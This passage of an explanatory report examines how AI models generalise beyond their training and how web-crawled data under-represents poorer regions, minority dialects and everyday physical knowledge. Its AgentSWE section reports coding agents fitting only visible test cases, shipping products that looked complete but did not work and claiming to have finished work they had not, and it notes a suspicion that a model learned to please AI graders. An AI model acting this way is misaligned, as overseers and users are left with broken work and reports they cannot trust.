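By mid-2026, "almost certain failure" was too strong a claim. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game released after the model's training data ended. The model could presumably draw on what people had written about the first Slay the Spire, so the game was only partly new. In October 2026, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that the leading models won more than 90% of their games in the series at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the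 hardest. Months earlier, such models could barely win at all. None of these results meets the standard Togelius and colleagues proposed, which covers a hundred very different games.

Epoch AI also tested whether models get better at a game by playing it repeatedly. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game about exploring a wilderness. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it involves very little spatial reasoning. People need two to four hours to play the part the test covers, and may need dozens of attempts to master the game.

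Each model got the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, then played through the game 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and learn from their mistakes. It also told them that only their scores in the last fifth of the attempts would count, which left the early attempts free for experimenting. Yet in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of learning.

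This does not contradict the results on ARC-AGI-3. In those games the rules are hidden but simple, and the player sees the effect of each move immediately. In Earthborne Rangers the rules are known, but a bad decision may not cause harm until hours later, which makes it much harder to identify. A model's weights also stay the same between attempts, so its notes are the only way to carry over what it learns. Training may rarely reward a model for notes that help many games later, although the scores alone cannot show that this is the cause. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not show how the models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 would perform.

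Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives models sequences of related tasks, 301 in all, and reports that its highest-ranked systems benefited from earlier tasks. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in such tests, but differences in the tasks could equally explain why its findings differ from Epoch AI's.

### Software that works only on the visible cases

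Programming is among the skills that current models are trained on most heavily, but they can still produce work that fails in new situations. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) describes a test in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents. Each coding agent gets a description of what the finished agent must do and some example cases. The researchers then try the finished agent on cases that the coding agent never saw.

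The strongest coding agent averaged 19.1 when creating a new product and 31.6 when editing an existing one. When optimising a product, no agent closed more than an average of 5% of the remaining distance to the target. Some products fitted little beyond the example cases. Others looked complete but did not work, and agents also reported finishing things that, according to their own records, they had not finished. The low averages therefore reflect both poor generalisation and unreliability.

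Fitting the example cases resembles what happened to CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels, except that it happens within a single job, in the software the agent writes. The agent may well be able to write something more general, but if its training rewarded it for passing the tests it could see, it had no reason to. The researchers therefore plan to work on training that rewards performance on unseen cases.

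An agent in this position also has to judge its own work from limited evidence. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, distinguishes between knowing which of two versions is better and knowing whether either will work in practice, and predicts that the first will be easier. If so, a coding agent could reliably pick its best version and still badly misjudge how good it is.

### A new answer in mathematics

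In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square, for example, form four such pairs, one for each side. Erdős proposed that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than the conjecture allows, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

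Nobody had known the answer, so the model cannot have memorized it. That makes the problem more novel than a new level of a game, which a designer has already solved. But the problem was also familiar, because points, distances and the standards of a valid proof were the same as in the mathematics the model had trained on. A model can also practice on huge numbers of problems in this field, because a program can check formal proofs automatically.

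The result refutes the idea that models can only repeat what is in their training data. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar rules or problems whose answers nobody can check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made a similar objection to the enthusiasm about later OpenAI results. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he calls it a fallacy of composition to assume that what is true of one part, here mathematics, is true of the whole.

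A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus complains that OpenAI did not disclose which other problems its model had failed to solve. He also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between solving open problems and building theory. A proof is right or wrong, but people judge a new theory partly by whether it turns out to be useful, which no program can score during training.

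### Lee's argument about office work

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) thinks that models' abilities differ between fields because companies can reproduce some fields better than others in training. He borrows the idea of the simulation-to-reality gap from robotics, where simulated practice works better for walking than for hammering. Programming and mathematics have almost no such gap, he argues. A Python program follows the same rules in training as in a company's product, and a proof that a computer accepts will usually satisfy mathematicians too.

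Most office jobs involve clients, colleagues and events in the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore expects AI to replace office workers more slowly than its success in mathematics would suggest, and doubts that massive disruption will reach other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Some current scores fit his argument. Claude Fable 5.2 solves most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Mowshowitz reports that it scored only 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work and that GPT-6 Astra scored only 8.6%. Mowshowitz also complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He suspects that it has learned to produce answers that AI graders rate highly, which may not be the answers users prefer. This is one writer's impression, and some of the users he quotes like the model very much.

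In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and deals with artificial suppliers and customers. Fable 5.2 did poorly. It placed small orders, paid 40% more for its goods and had trouble remembering things. It also suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps to test it, which was reasonable because the whole business was a test. This suspicion supports Lee's premise that simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. It also makes the score a poor guide to how the model would run a real business.

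Other evidence fits less well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking the same model to start a company. It screened 22 ideas, then read public records from 201 city and county governments to find parks and water projects that were likely to need equipment. It turned the results into a newsletter for sales representatives, with prices and a marketing plan. Much office work consists of research and writing like this, which a model can do without meeting anyone. Selling the newsletter does involve interacting with people, which Mollick's own definition of general AI leaves out.

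Results in robotics are harder for Lee to explain, because handling objects is one of his main examples of something that is hard to simulate. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, briefly led a robot control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. However, the benchmark is itself a simulation, and the model has to pause for seconds between movements.

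An exact simulation does not guarantee success either. Lee counts Go among the games with a very small gap, and its rules are identical in training and in use. KataGo still lost to opponents who used a ring tactic that had not come up in its self-play. The results of *AgentSWE* raise a similar problem for programming. Code runs the same way every time, but a customer's next request may be unlike any of the training examples.

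Lee's explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. Legal work differs from programming in many ways besides the people involved, including how strictly examiners grade it and how much companies have invested in training for it. A proper test would compare tasks that differ only in how much they depend on other people's reactions.

### Whether people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people was about how they learn as well as what they can do at any moment. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he pointed out that a teenager learning to drive notices mistakes without anyone scoring each attempt. He accepted that evolution could give people a head start in seeing and moving, but argued that mathematics and programming, which people also learn reliably, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He inferred that people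 may have a better way of learning.

Jerry Tworek, who used to work on OpenAI's reasoning models, has a similar view. He describes human learning as robust and says that models have no good mechanism for changing their beliefs after a failure (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*).

The main reply is that people who seem to learn from almost nothing have been learning for years. Togelius and colleagues point out that a new video game player already knows from life that objects fall, doors open and enemies should be avoided, and that game designers rely on this knowledge. Babies take 18 to 24 months to learn to recognise and identify individual objects. If such experience explains the human advantage, models might catch up through broader training, without a new method of learning.

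The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this reply. The score counts only the moves a player makes in the new game, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra learned faster than the median person, without any change to its weights while it played. But its earlier training may have included many similar games, whereas the human testers were members of the public with no special preparation. It was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% for about $75 a game.

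Sutskever's argument is harder to rebut for the game Earthborne Rangers. People can spend dozens of attempts mastering it, learning from each one. The models that Epoch AI tested in July had the full rules and up to 30 attempts, but they played about as well at the end as at the start.

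## What the internet records and what it leaves out

A language model learns mostly from text and pictures that somebody chose to put online, whereas people draw on years of everyday experience. Knowing how selective this online material is helps in judging whether the selection distorts what models perceive.

### From an event to a training example

Suppose a cook steadies a wobbling pot by wedging a flat stone under it. A model can learn from this only if somebody notices it, and the cook may not, after doing it every day for years. Somebody then has to photograph it or write it down, and people photograph ordinary lunches far less often than wedding meals. Somebody also has to post the photo or description online, and a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, has to find it.

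Many developers get their web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a free archive about once a month. Its February 2026 crawl holds 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026), which is only a sample of the web. Pew Research Center, which uses the archive in its studies, notes that pages behind paywalls and logins are probably underrepresented. The crawler also can't reach a picture that a cook shares only in a family chat.

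Developers then filter out spam, menus, duplicates and other unwanted text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules behind C4, an English dataset made from a single crawl. C4 leaves out lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. A page whose only text is a one-line caption about the pot would be left out. Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. Filtered Common Crawl pages supplied 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Wikipedia supplied 3%.

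All these steps can go into one formula. Let $w_i$ be the share of things of kind $i$ in the world, and $r_i$ the chance that one of them gets through every step. Its share of the data is then

$$d_i = \frac{w_i r_i}{\sum_j w_j r_j}$$

How often something appears in the data is proportional to how often it happens in the world times its chance of being recorded. Being recorded takes several steps, and the chances of passing each step multiply, so moderate disadvantages become large ones. Something that is 2.7 times less likely than the alternatives to pass each of three steps is about 20 times less likely to pass all three.

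As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the world's kitchens have an open fire and no worktop, and that people photograph them one-twentieth as often as other kitchens. Their share of the photographs is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.55\%$$

Suppose also that a model trained on these photographs identifies objects correctly 50% of the time in kitchens with an open fire and 95% of the time in other kitchens. It scores 94.75% on test images from the internet, but 90.5% across the world's kitchens. Its error rate across the world's kitchens is nearly twice its error rate on the test, because the test images went through the same selection as the training images. Even the 90.5% overstates how well the model works for a household with an open fire, where its accuracy is 50%.

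However, the 50% is an assumption. And 0.55% of a billion kitchen photographs is still 5.5 million, which could be plenty to learn from.

### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl reports how many of its pages come from each domain ending, such as .de for Germany, and groups the endings by continent. These are some of the shares, in per cent:

| Domain endings | 2012 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
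| .com and .net | 61.3 | 76.4 | 45.0 |
| Europe | 22.8 | 6.0 | 29.7 |
| Asia | 2.8 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| South America | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| North America | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Oceania | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Africa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but its domain endings account for only 0.6% of the pages. The endings are a rough guide to where pages come from, since anyone can use .com. North America ranks below South America mainly because most websites in the United States use .com or another general ending. The shares also depend heavily on the crawler. Europe's share fell from 22.8% to 6.0% in a single year, and the web itself can hardly have changed that fast.

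English is by far the most common language on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Common Crawl labels and found that in August 2026, 36% of usable pages were only in English, 25% combined English with another language and 37% had no English. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it knew. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1% of a recent crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is uncertain because Keenable found speaker numbers for only seven of those languages.

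The imbalance seems to be greater in the datasets developers make from these crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives the sizes of two popular ones. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English. FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. The units differ, but there is clearly more English than all the other languages combined.

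### What the filters remove

C4's filters cut 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million, and 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. Most of the removed text was presumably junk. But one filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of the pages it removed and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups of documents. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

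The team also used a statistical model built from tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished dataset, C4, and restoring the lost pages would raise that to only about 0.11%, so the list was not the main reason for its scarcity. Either most of the shortage arose before this filtering, or the model did not recognise the dialect in texts longer than a tweet.

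Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles writing that developers consider good. GPT-3's filter learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score 1 percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

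Subject matter had a bigger influence, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scoring 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, although people need these words to explain how they do something. The filter's scores also did not indicate accuracy, since reliable and unreliable news sources scored about equally.

These two audits describe datasets from 2019 and 2020. Some developers now use a language model to rate each page against a written definition of quality, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering still removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because software often misidentifies them.

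Word lists are also still in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared C4's list with three other filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates do not show how much of all writing about either group the list would remove, because the sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged.

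Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences that automated systems disagreed on, so the filters' usual error rate may well be lower. A filter meant to catch toxic language wrongly flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it, which is the sort of practical physical knowledge that is hard to find in text.

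Small technical settings can matter as much as the choice of filter. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports that the default settings removed 21.3% of its literature collections. The loss fell to 4.3% after the developers lifted a length limit and changed a rule that looks for common words, so that it ignored the vowel marks often printed in Arabic literature. Other exclusions are deliberate. To remove propaganda, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) sorted Russian pages into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including many that were not propaganda.

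### Where the pictures come from

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) traced pictures of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, in three large datasets of images with English captions. A language model found place names in the captions and matched them to countries, and a second program discarded pictures that did not show the subject.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures that could be matched to a country. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) but only weakly with its population. Shares also varied greatly with the language of the captions, and South American countries accounted for 26.4% of the pictures with Spanish captions.

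Some countries have more beaches or cars than others, so a dataset shouldn't have equal numbers of pictures from every country. For eight subjects, the researchers compared the largest dataset with real-world statistics. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real share. By this standard, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented for houses, and 33.8% on average across the eight subjects.

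Kitchens are harder to trace, because 83% of the kitchen captions in that dataset name no place. The omissions may not be random. Someone who photographs a kitchen in Morocco for English-speaking readers has a reason to mention Morocco, while an estate agent in Ohio may just write "modern kitchen". If so, the real imbalance is greater than it appears from the captions.

The ranking of countries also depends on the counting method. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched a related dataset for the names of countries only, and China came first with 1.78 million captions, ahead of the United States with 1.67 million. A caption for a picture of Chicago seldom names the country, so this search probably misses many American pictures that Basu and colleagues' method would catch.

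Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less varied, and a great many show mountains, views or bridges. Kitchens and bedrooms were the least varied of the 20 subjects. But the researchers measured variety with CLIP, a network itself trained on internet images, so they may have missed differences between kinds of kitchen that are rare in those images.

### What people leave unsaid

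Even a complete copy of everything ever written would be a distorted record of the world, because people write about what they find worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times, but "was on time" only 24,000 times.

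Their accident figures can be used to estimate how likely an event is to be recorded. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contained 269,158 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 603,933 of plane crashes. That is about 2.7 mentions per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash, so plane crashes were mentioned roughly 2,700 times as often per crash. The text covers more years and countries than the accident figures do, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

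Gordon and Van Durme attribute the pattern to how people communicate. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so they mention a blue pencil but not a yellow one, and a man with one leg but not a man with two. They also leave out unusual things that nobody cares about, such as a scratch on someone's arm.

The internet's bias toward unusual events sometimes helps an agent that has to deal with them. Few people ever experience a plane crash or a house fire, but much has been written about both. But the internet leaves out much of the ordinary background that makes unusual things stand out.

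Text can reveal some of that background, because sentences often imply what they do not state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme recommended collecting such sentences instead of counting direct statements. A modern language model trains on all of them, so it may correctly rank breathing as more common than murder.

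Implication does not help with facts that people never put into words. Gordon and Van Durme point out that children learn some facts by handling objects before they can talk, such as that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can grab something out of reach. Adults rarely have a reason to write these facts down.

Touch and force are even harder to record. A page about washing up may include advice to hold a wet glass firmly, but a dishwashing robot needs data on how hard to squeeze and how the pressure on its fingertips changes just before the glass slips. People who wash dishes don't know these numbers either, and a video shows how their fingers move but not how hard they press. People also tend to leave more out when they describe a routine skill as they get better at it, because they stop noticing the details. An experienced cook, for example, no longer notices most of the corrections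 that keep food from burning.

Other knowledge, such as which path floods after heavy rain or how a particular workshop sharpens its tools, passes from person to person by speech. It may exist only in a language that its speakers seldom write. Recordings could capture some of it, but they are unevenly distributed too. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) cites an audit of public training datasets by Longpre and colleagues, in which organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the text tokens and less than 0.2% of the hours of recordings.

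### Text that models wrote

The web also contains more and more text that no person wrote, some of it older than chatbots. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents there came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google had translated many of these by machine.

Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2019, and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. In August 2026, the share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

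*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the same archive. The study found clear signs of AI in 10% of English pages from July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. It used one of the same detectors, but reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for AI text the detector had missed. The true share of English pages containing AI text is therefore quite uncertain, though both studies found a rapid rise.

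AI text has spread fastest on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, compared with 11.6% on the most connected. The obscure sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant. People like these are among the few who might describe an uncommon trade from experience, and a chatbot writing for them may replace their details with more typical ones.

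A more drastic worry is model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on the output of earlier models. Rare things disappear first. If a model generates 100 pictures of kitchens, and each has a 0.55% chance of showing an open-fire kitchen, there is a 57% chance that none of them will show one. A second model trained only on those pictures could not learn that such kitchens exist.

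Shumailov and colleagues produced this kind of decline in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The decline was most severe when generated text completely replaced the human text. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that in practice new text is added to the old. They worked out the consequences for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a straight line to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on. The total therefore never exceeds

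$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original error. Language models are far more complicated than this, but the web resembles the second case more than the first. Most pages still seem to be human writing, and developers can go back to crawls from before 2022. A total collapse therefore looks unlikely. Old crawls are no help with anything that has happened since, however, and they have the same gaps as before.

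### Data made for training

Developers increasingly add data that they have generated or paid for. The training data for Jais 3 includes 12.4 million documents described as style rewrites, alongside 73.8 million from a general Arabic collection. The developers had to filter out refusals by a language model, so a model evidently did the rewriting. Other companies hire people to write worked examples, or buy such examples from specialist firms. The leading laboratories rarely disclose how much of their training data they generated or paid for, so outsiders cannot tell how far such data compensates for the gaps in the web.

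Some projects are also trying to collect more data from places that the web covers badly. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project, aims to train a model entirely on data from the region, emphasizing local knowledge. Common Crawl is working on languages that web datasets often overlook, according to its director, Rich Skrenta (2026, in *Q2 2026 Update*).

Generated data is useful for changing how often things appear in a training set. A model trained on a few thousand examples of open-fire kitchens can produce millions of variations, or describe them in another dialect. But it cannot supply a measurement nobody has taken, such as the grip force needed to hold a wet glass. This is one reason robot developers pay people to record themselves doing chores.

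## Tests of what internet-trained models recognise and understand

To find out whether models share the gaps in the internet's record, researchers test them on pictures from other sources.

### Household objects by country and income

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial image-recognition services and one system trained on public data, using pictures of 117 kinds of object. The pictures came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things, such as soap and stoves, taken in homes around the world, with each household's income recorded. Each system made five guesses per picture, and human judges accepted the answer if any guess matched the label.

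All six services did worse on items from poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. When shown soap from a home in Nepal, the services suggested bread, cake, burgers and other food.

DeVries and colleagues think some objects look different from place to place and others appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They also note that most developers collect training pictures with English search terms. The same search in Hindi returns visibly different photographs.

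But some of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street often labels an object by its use, so a clay pot that keeps food cool counts as a refrigerator, and charcoal that a family in Malawi uses to clean teeth counts as toothpaste. A system that answers "charcoal" may be marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) had language models name the object in each picture, and on average about 38% of the names did not match the label.

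In a test of CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with captions, describing objects by their function ("provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed") narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points.

Newer networks still score poorly on Dollar Street. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. The network correctly identified 85.4% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, but only 62.3% of those in Dollar Street. Because so many of Dollar Street's labels are doubtful, even a perfect system would probably score well below 100%, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the network's errors.

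### Objects in unusual positions

Photographs on the internet also tend to show things from predictable angles. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed this pattern by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. They followed randomly chosen instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to point the camera from. The 50,000 pictures show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the best networks of the time did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet.

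Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many of the dataset's pictures were cluttered, while the networks had learned mostly from pictures of single objects. Cropping each picture to the relevant object recovered about 10–15% of the lost performance, but a large gap remained.

This gap has since closed. Meta's network scored 88.2% on the 113 shared kinds of object, slightly more than on ImageNet, although having fewer kinds to choose from may have made the test easier. It scored 79.0% on all 313 kinds. Bolya and colleagues achieved some of this progress without new pictures, gaining 2.4 points on ObjectNet by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring a fixed set of 2.3 billion during training.

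More varied training data also helped. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, handled unusual pictures much better than earlier networks that were equally accurate on ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for this: the number of training pictures, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text in testing, and the mathematical objective.

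Researchers found the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and used them to train a model the way CLIP was trained. The model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions could not explain CLIP's advantage. The variety of CLIP's training pictures explained most of that advantage, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. This is strong evidence that broader training reduces performance losses in unfamiliar situations, at least for recognising objects.

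### Objects in unusual company

Even billions of varied pictures leave some regularities in place. Toasters usually appear near other kitchen equipment, for example, so a model can partly rely on the surroundings to recognise one. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is with a quantity called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\left[p(i,j)/(p(i)\,p(j))\right]}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

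Here $p(i)$ is the share of pictures that contain object $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both objects. NPMI is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for unrelated objects and −1 for objects that never appear together. If toasters are in 1% of pictures, microwaves in 2% and both in 0.5%, they appear together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is 0.61.

In tests on real photographs, several types of model did 5.4 to 11.0 points worse when an object had unusual neighbours. More training data did not necessarily narrow this gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, and 11.0 for a similar model trained on 2 billion. Larger networks had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely.

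The team also generated realistic scenes containing objects that never appear together in COCO, a standard collection of photographs. People named the main object in 98.3% of ordinary scenes and 97.3% of these unusual ones, while the accuracy of a network fine-tuned on COCO fell from 98% to 67%.

Another version trained on pictures with extra objects pasted in that were unlikely to appear there. It found the main object in 97% of the strange generated scenes, though this figure may be inflated because the same generator produced some of the training pictures. On real photographs, this training reduced the gap only from 5.5 points to 3.9, and pasting in objects at random worked nearly as well. Still, the experiment suggests that changing which objects appear together can improve recognition where simply adding more pictures does not.

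### Why rare things stay behind

Udandarao and colleagues studied the effect of frequency directly in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five sets of training data and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_{10} f$$

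Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore adds the same number of points, $b$. If $b$ is 10 and a model is right 80% of the time about a concept with a million training pictures, it will be right only 40% of the time about a concept with 100.

Making the whole dataset ten times larger adds 10 points to accuracy on both concepts, so the 40-point gap stays the same until accuracy on the common concept approaches 100%. If one concept is $m$ times as frequent as another, the gap is $b\log_{10} m$, whatever the size of the dataset. For example, if people photograph kitchens with open fires one-twentieth as often as other kitchens, the shortage lowers accuracy on them by 13 points at any dataset size. Targeted collection needs far fewer pictures, since 900 more of the rare concept would raise its accuracy by the same 10 points.

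The pattern held when the researchers accounted for how similar the training and test pictures were. The pattern is still a correlation, and rare things may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, later tested what a hundredfold increase in data does. They gave every model the same total amount of training, so models with fewer pictures repeated them more often. These are the results for the largest network, where lower numbers are better:

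| Different training pictures | ImageNet error (%) | Dollar Street error (%) | Dollar Street income disparity | GeoDE error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.6 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 billion | 25.6 | 48.6 | 33.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 billion | 24.9 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 4.8 |

Each tenfold increase in dataset size reduced the Dollar Street error by little more than one point, and the disparity between income groups hardly changed. The logarithmic relation would predict this pattern, but three dataset sizes are too few to confirm it. The smallest network was an exception, with the disparity falling from 32.5 to 29.0.

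GeoDE also contains photographs from many regions, but the models made few errors on it, and the disparity between regions was only about 3 points. It covers just 40 kinds of object, none of which is on Nwatu and colleagues' list of 100 culturally specific or otherwise uncommon objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots. Models may therefore recognise common objects well in unfamiliar countries but still fail on objects that are rare in their training data.

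More data did help with other tasks. A medium-sized network's accuracy at predicting where Dollar Street pictures came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when its training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pictures. Filtering the data for quality with CLIP improved results on tests centred on Western countries but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity.

The income gap also appears in text, though it looks smaller there. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), every model that answered geography questions from memory scored 1.0 to 5.8 points higher on high-income regions.

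### What a test score predicts elsewhere

ObjectNet and Dollar Street revealed weaknesses that ImageNet scores had not shown. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion article in PLOS Biology, describes the same problem in biology and medicine. Its most striking example is a network trained on over 3 million pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras in 18 American studies. The network was about 97% accurate on pictures from those studies, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

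They also cite research on tracking the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand. In tests on skin lesions and brain scans, a model's initial accuracy did not predict how well it withstood deliberately altered images.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that no test set can cover every combination of distance, angle, background and species that a camera in the wild might record. They want researchers to publish their test pictures and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled pictures, and they think a model can only be truly tested for a particular use with data from that use.

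The advice is sound, but the article also suggests that most or all current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. It presents no new data, and 36% was the animal model's worst result. The model was also specialised, so the example is weak evidence about models trained on billions of internet pictures.

Tests on familiar data can at least help a hospital choose between models, though they don't establish whether the model likely to do best is good enough to use. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) scored 44 chest X-ray models by how consistently they responded to successive X-rays of the same patient, compared with X-rays of different patients. The scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.86) with the models' performance on three outside collections of X-rays. On a fourth, which covered only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, but it rose to 0.66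 when the researchers based the scores on pneumonia alone.

Similar problems arise in models that don't use images. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a review, reports that models often do much worse on unfamiliar protein families and new combinations of mutations than on sequences close to those they trained on.

### Colours, streets and planets

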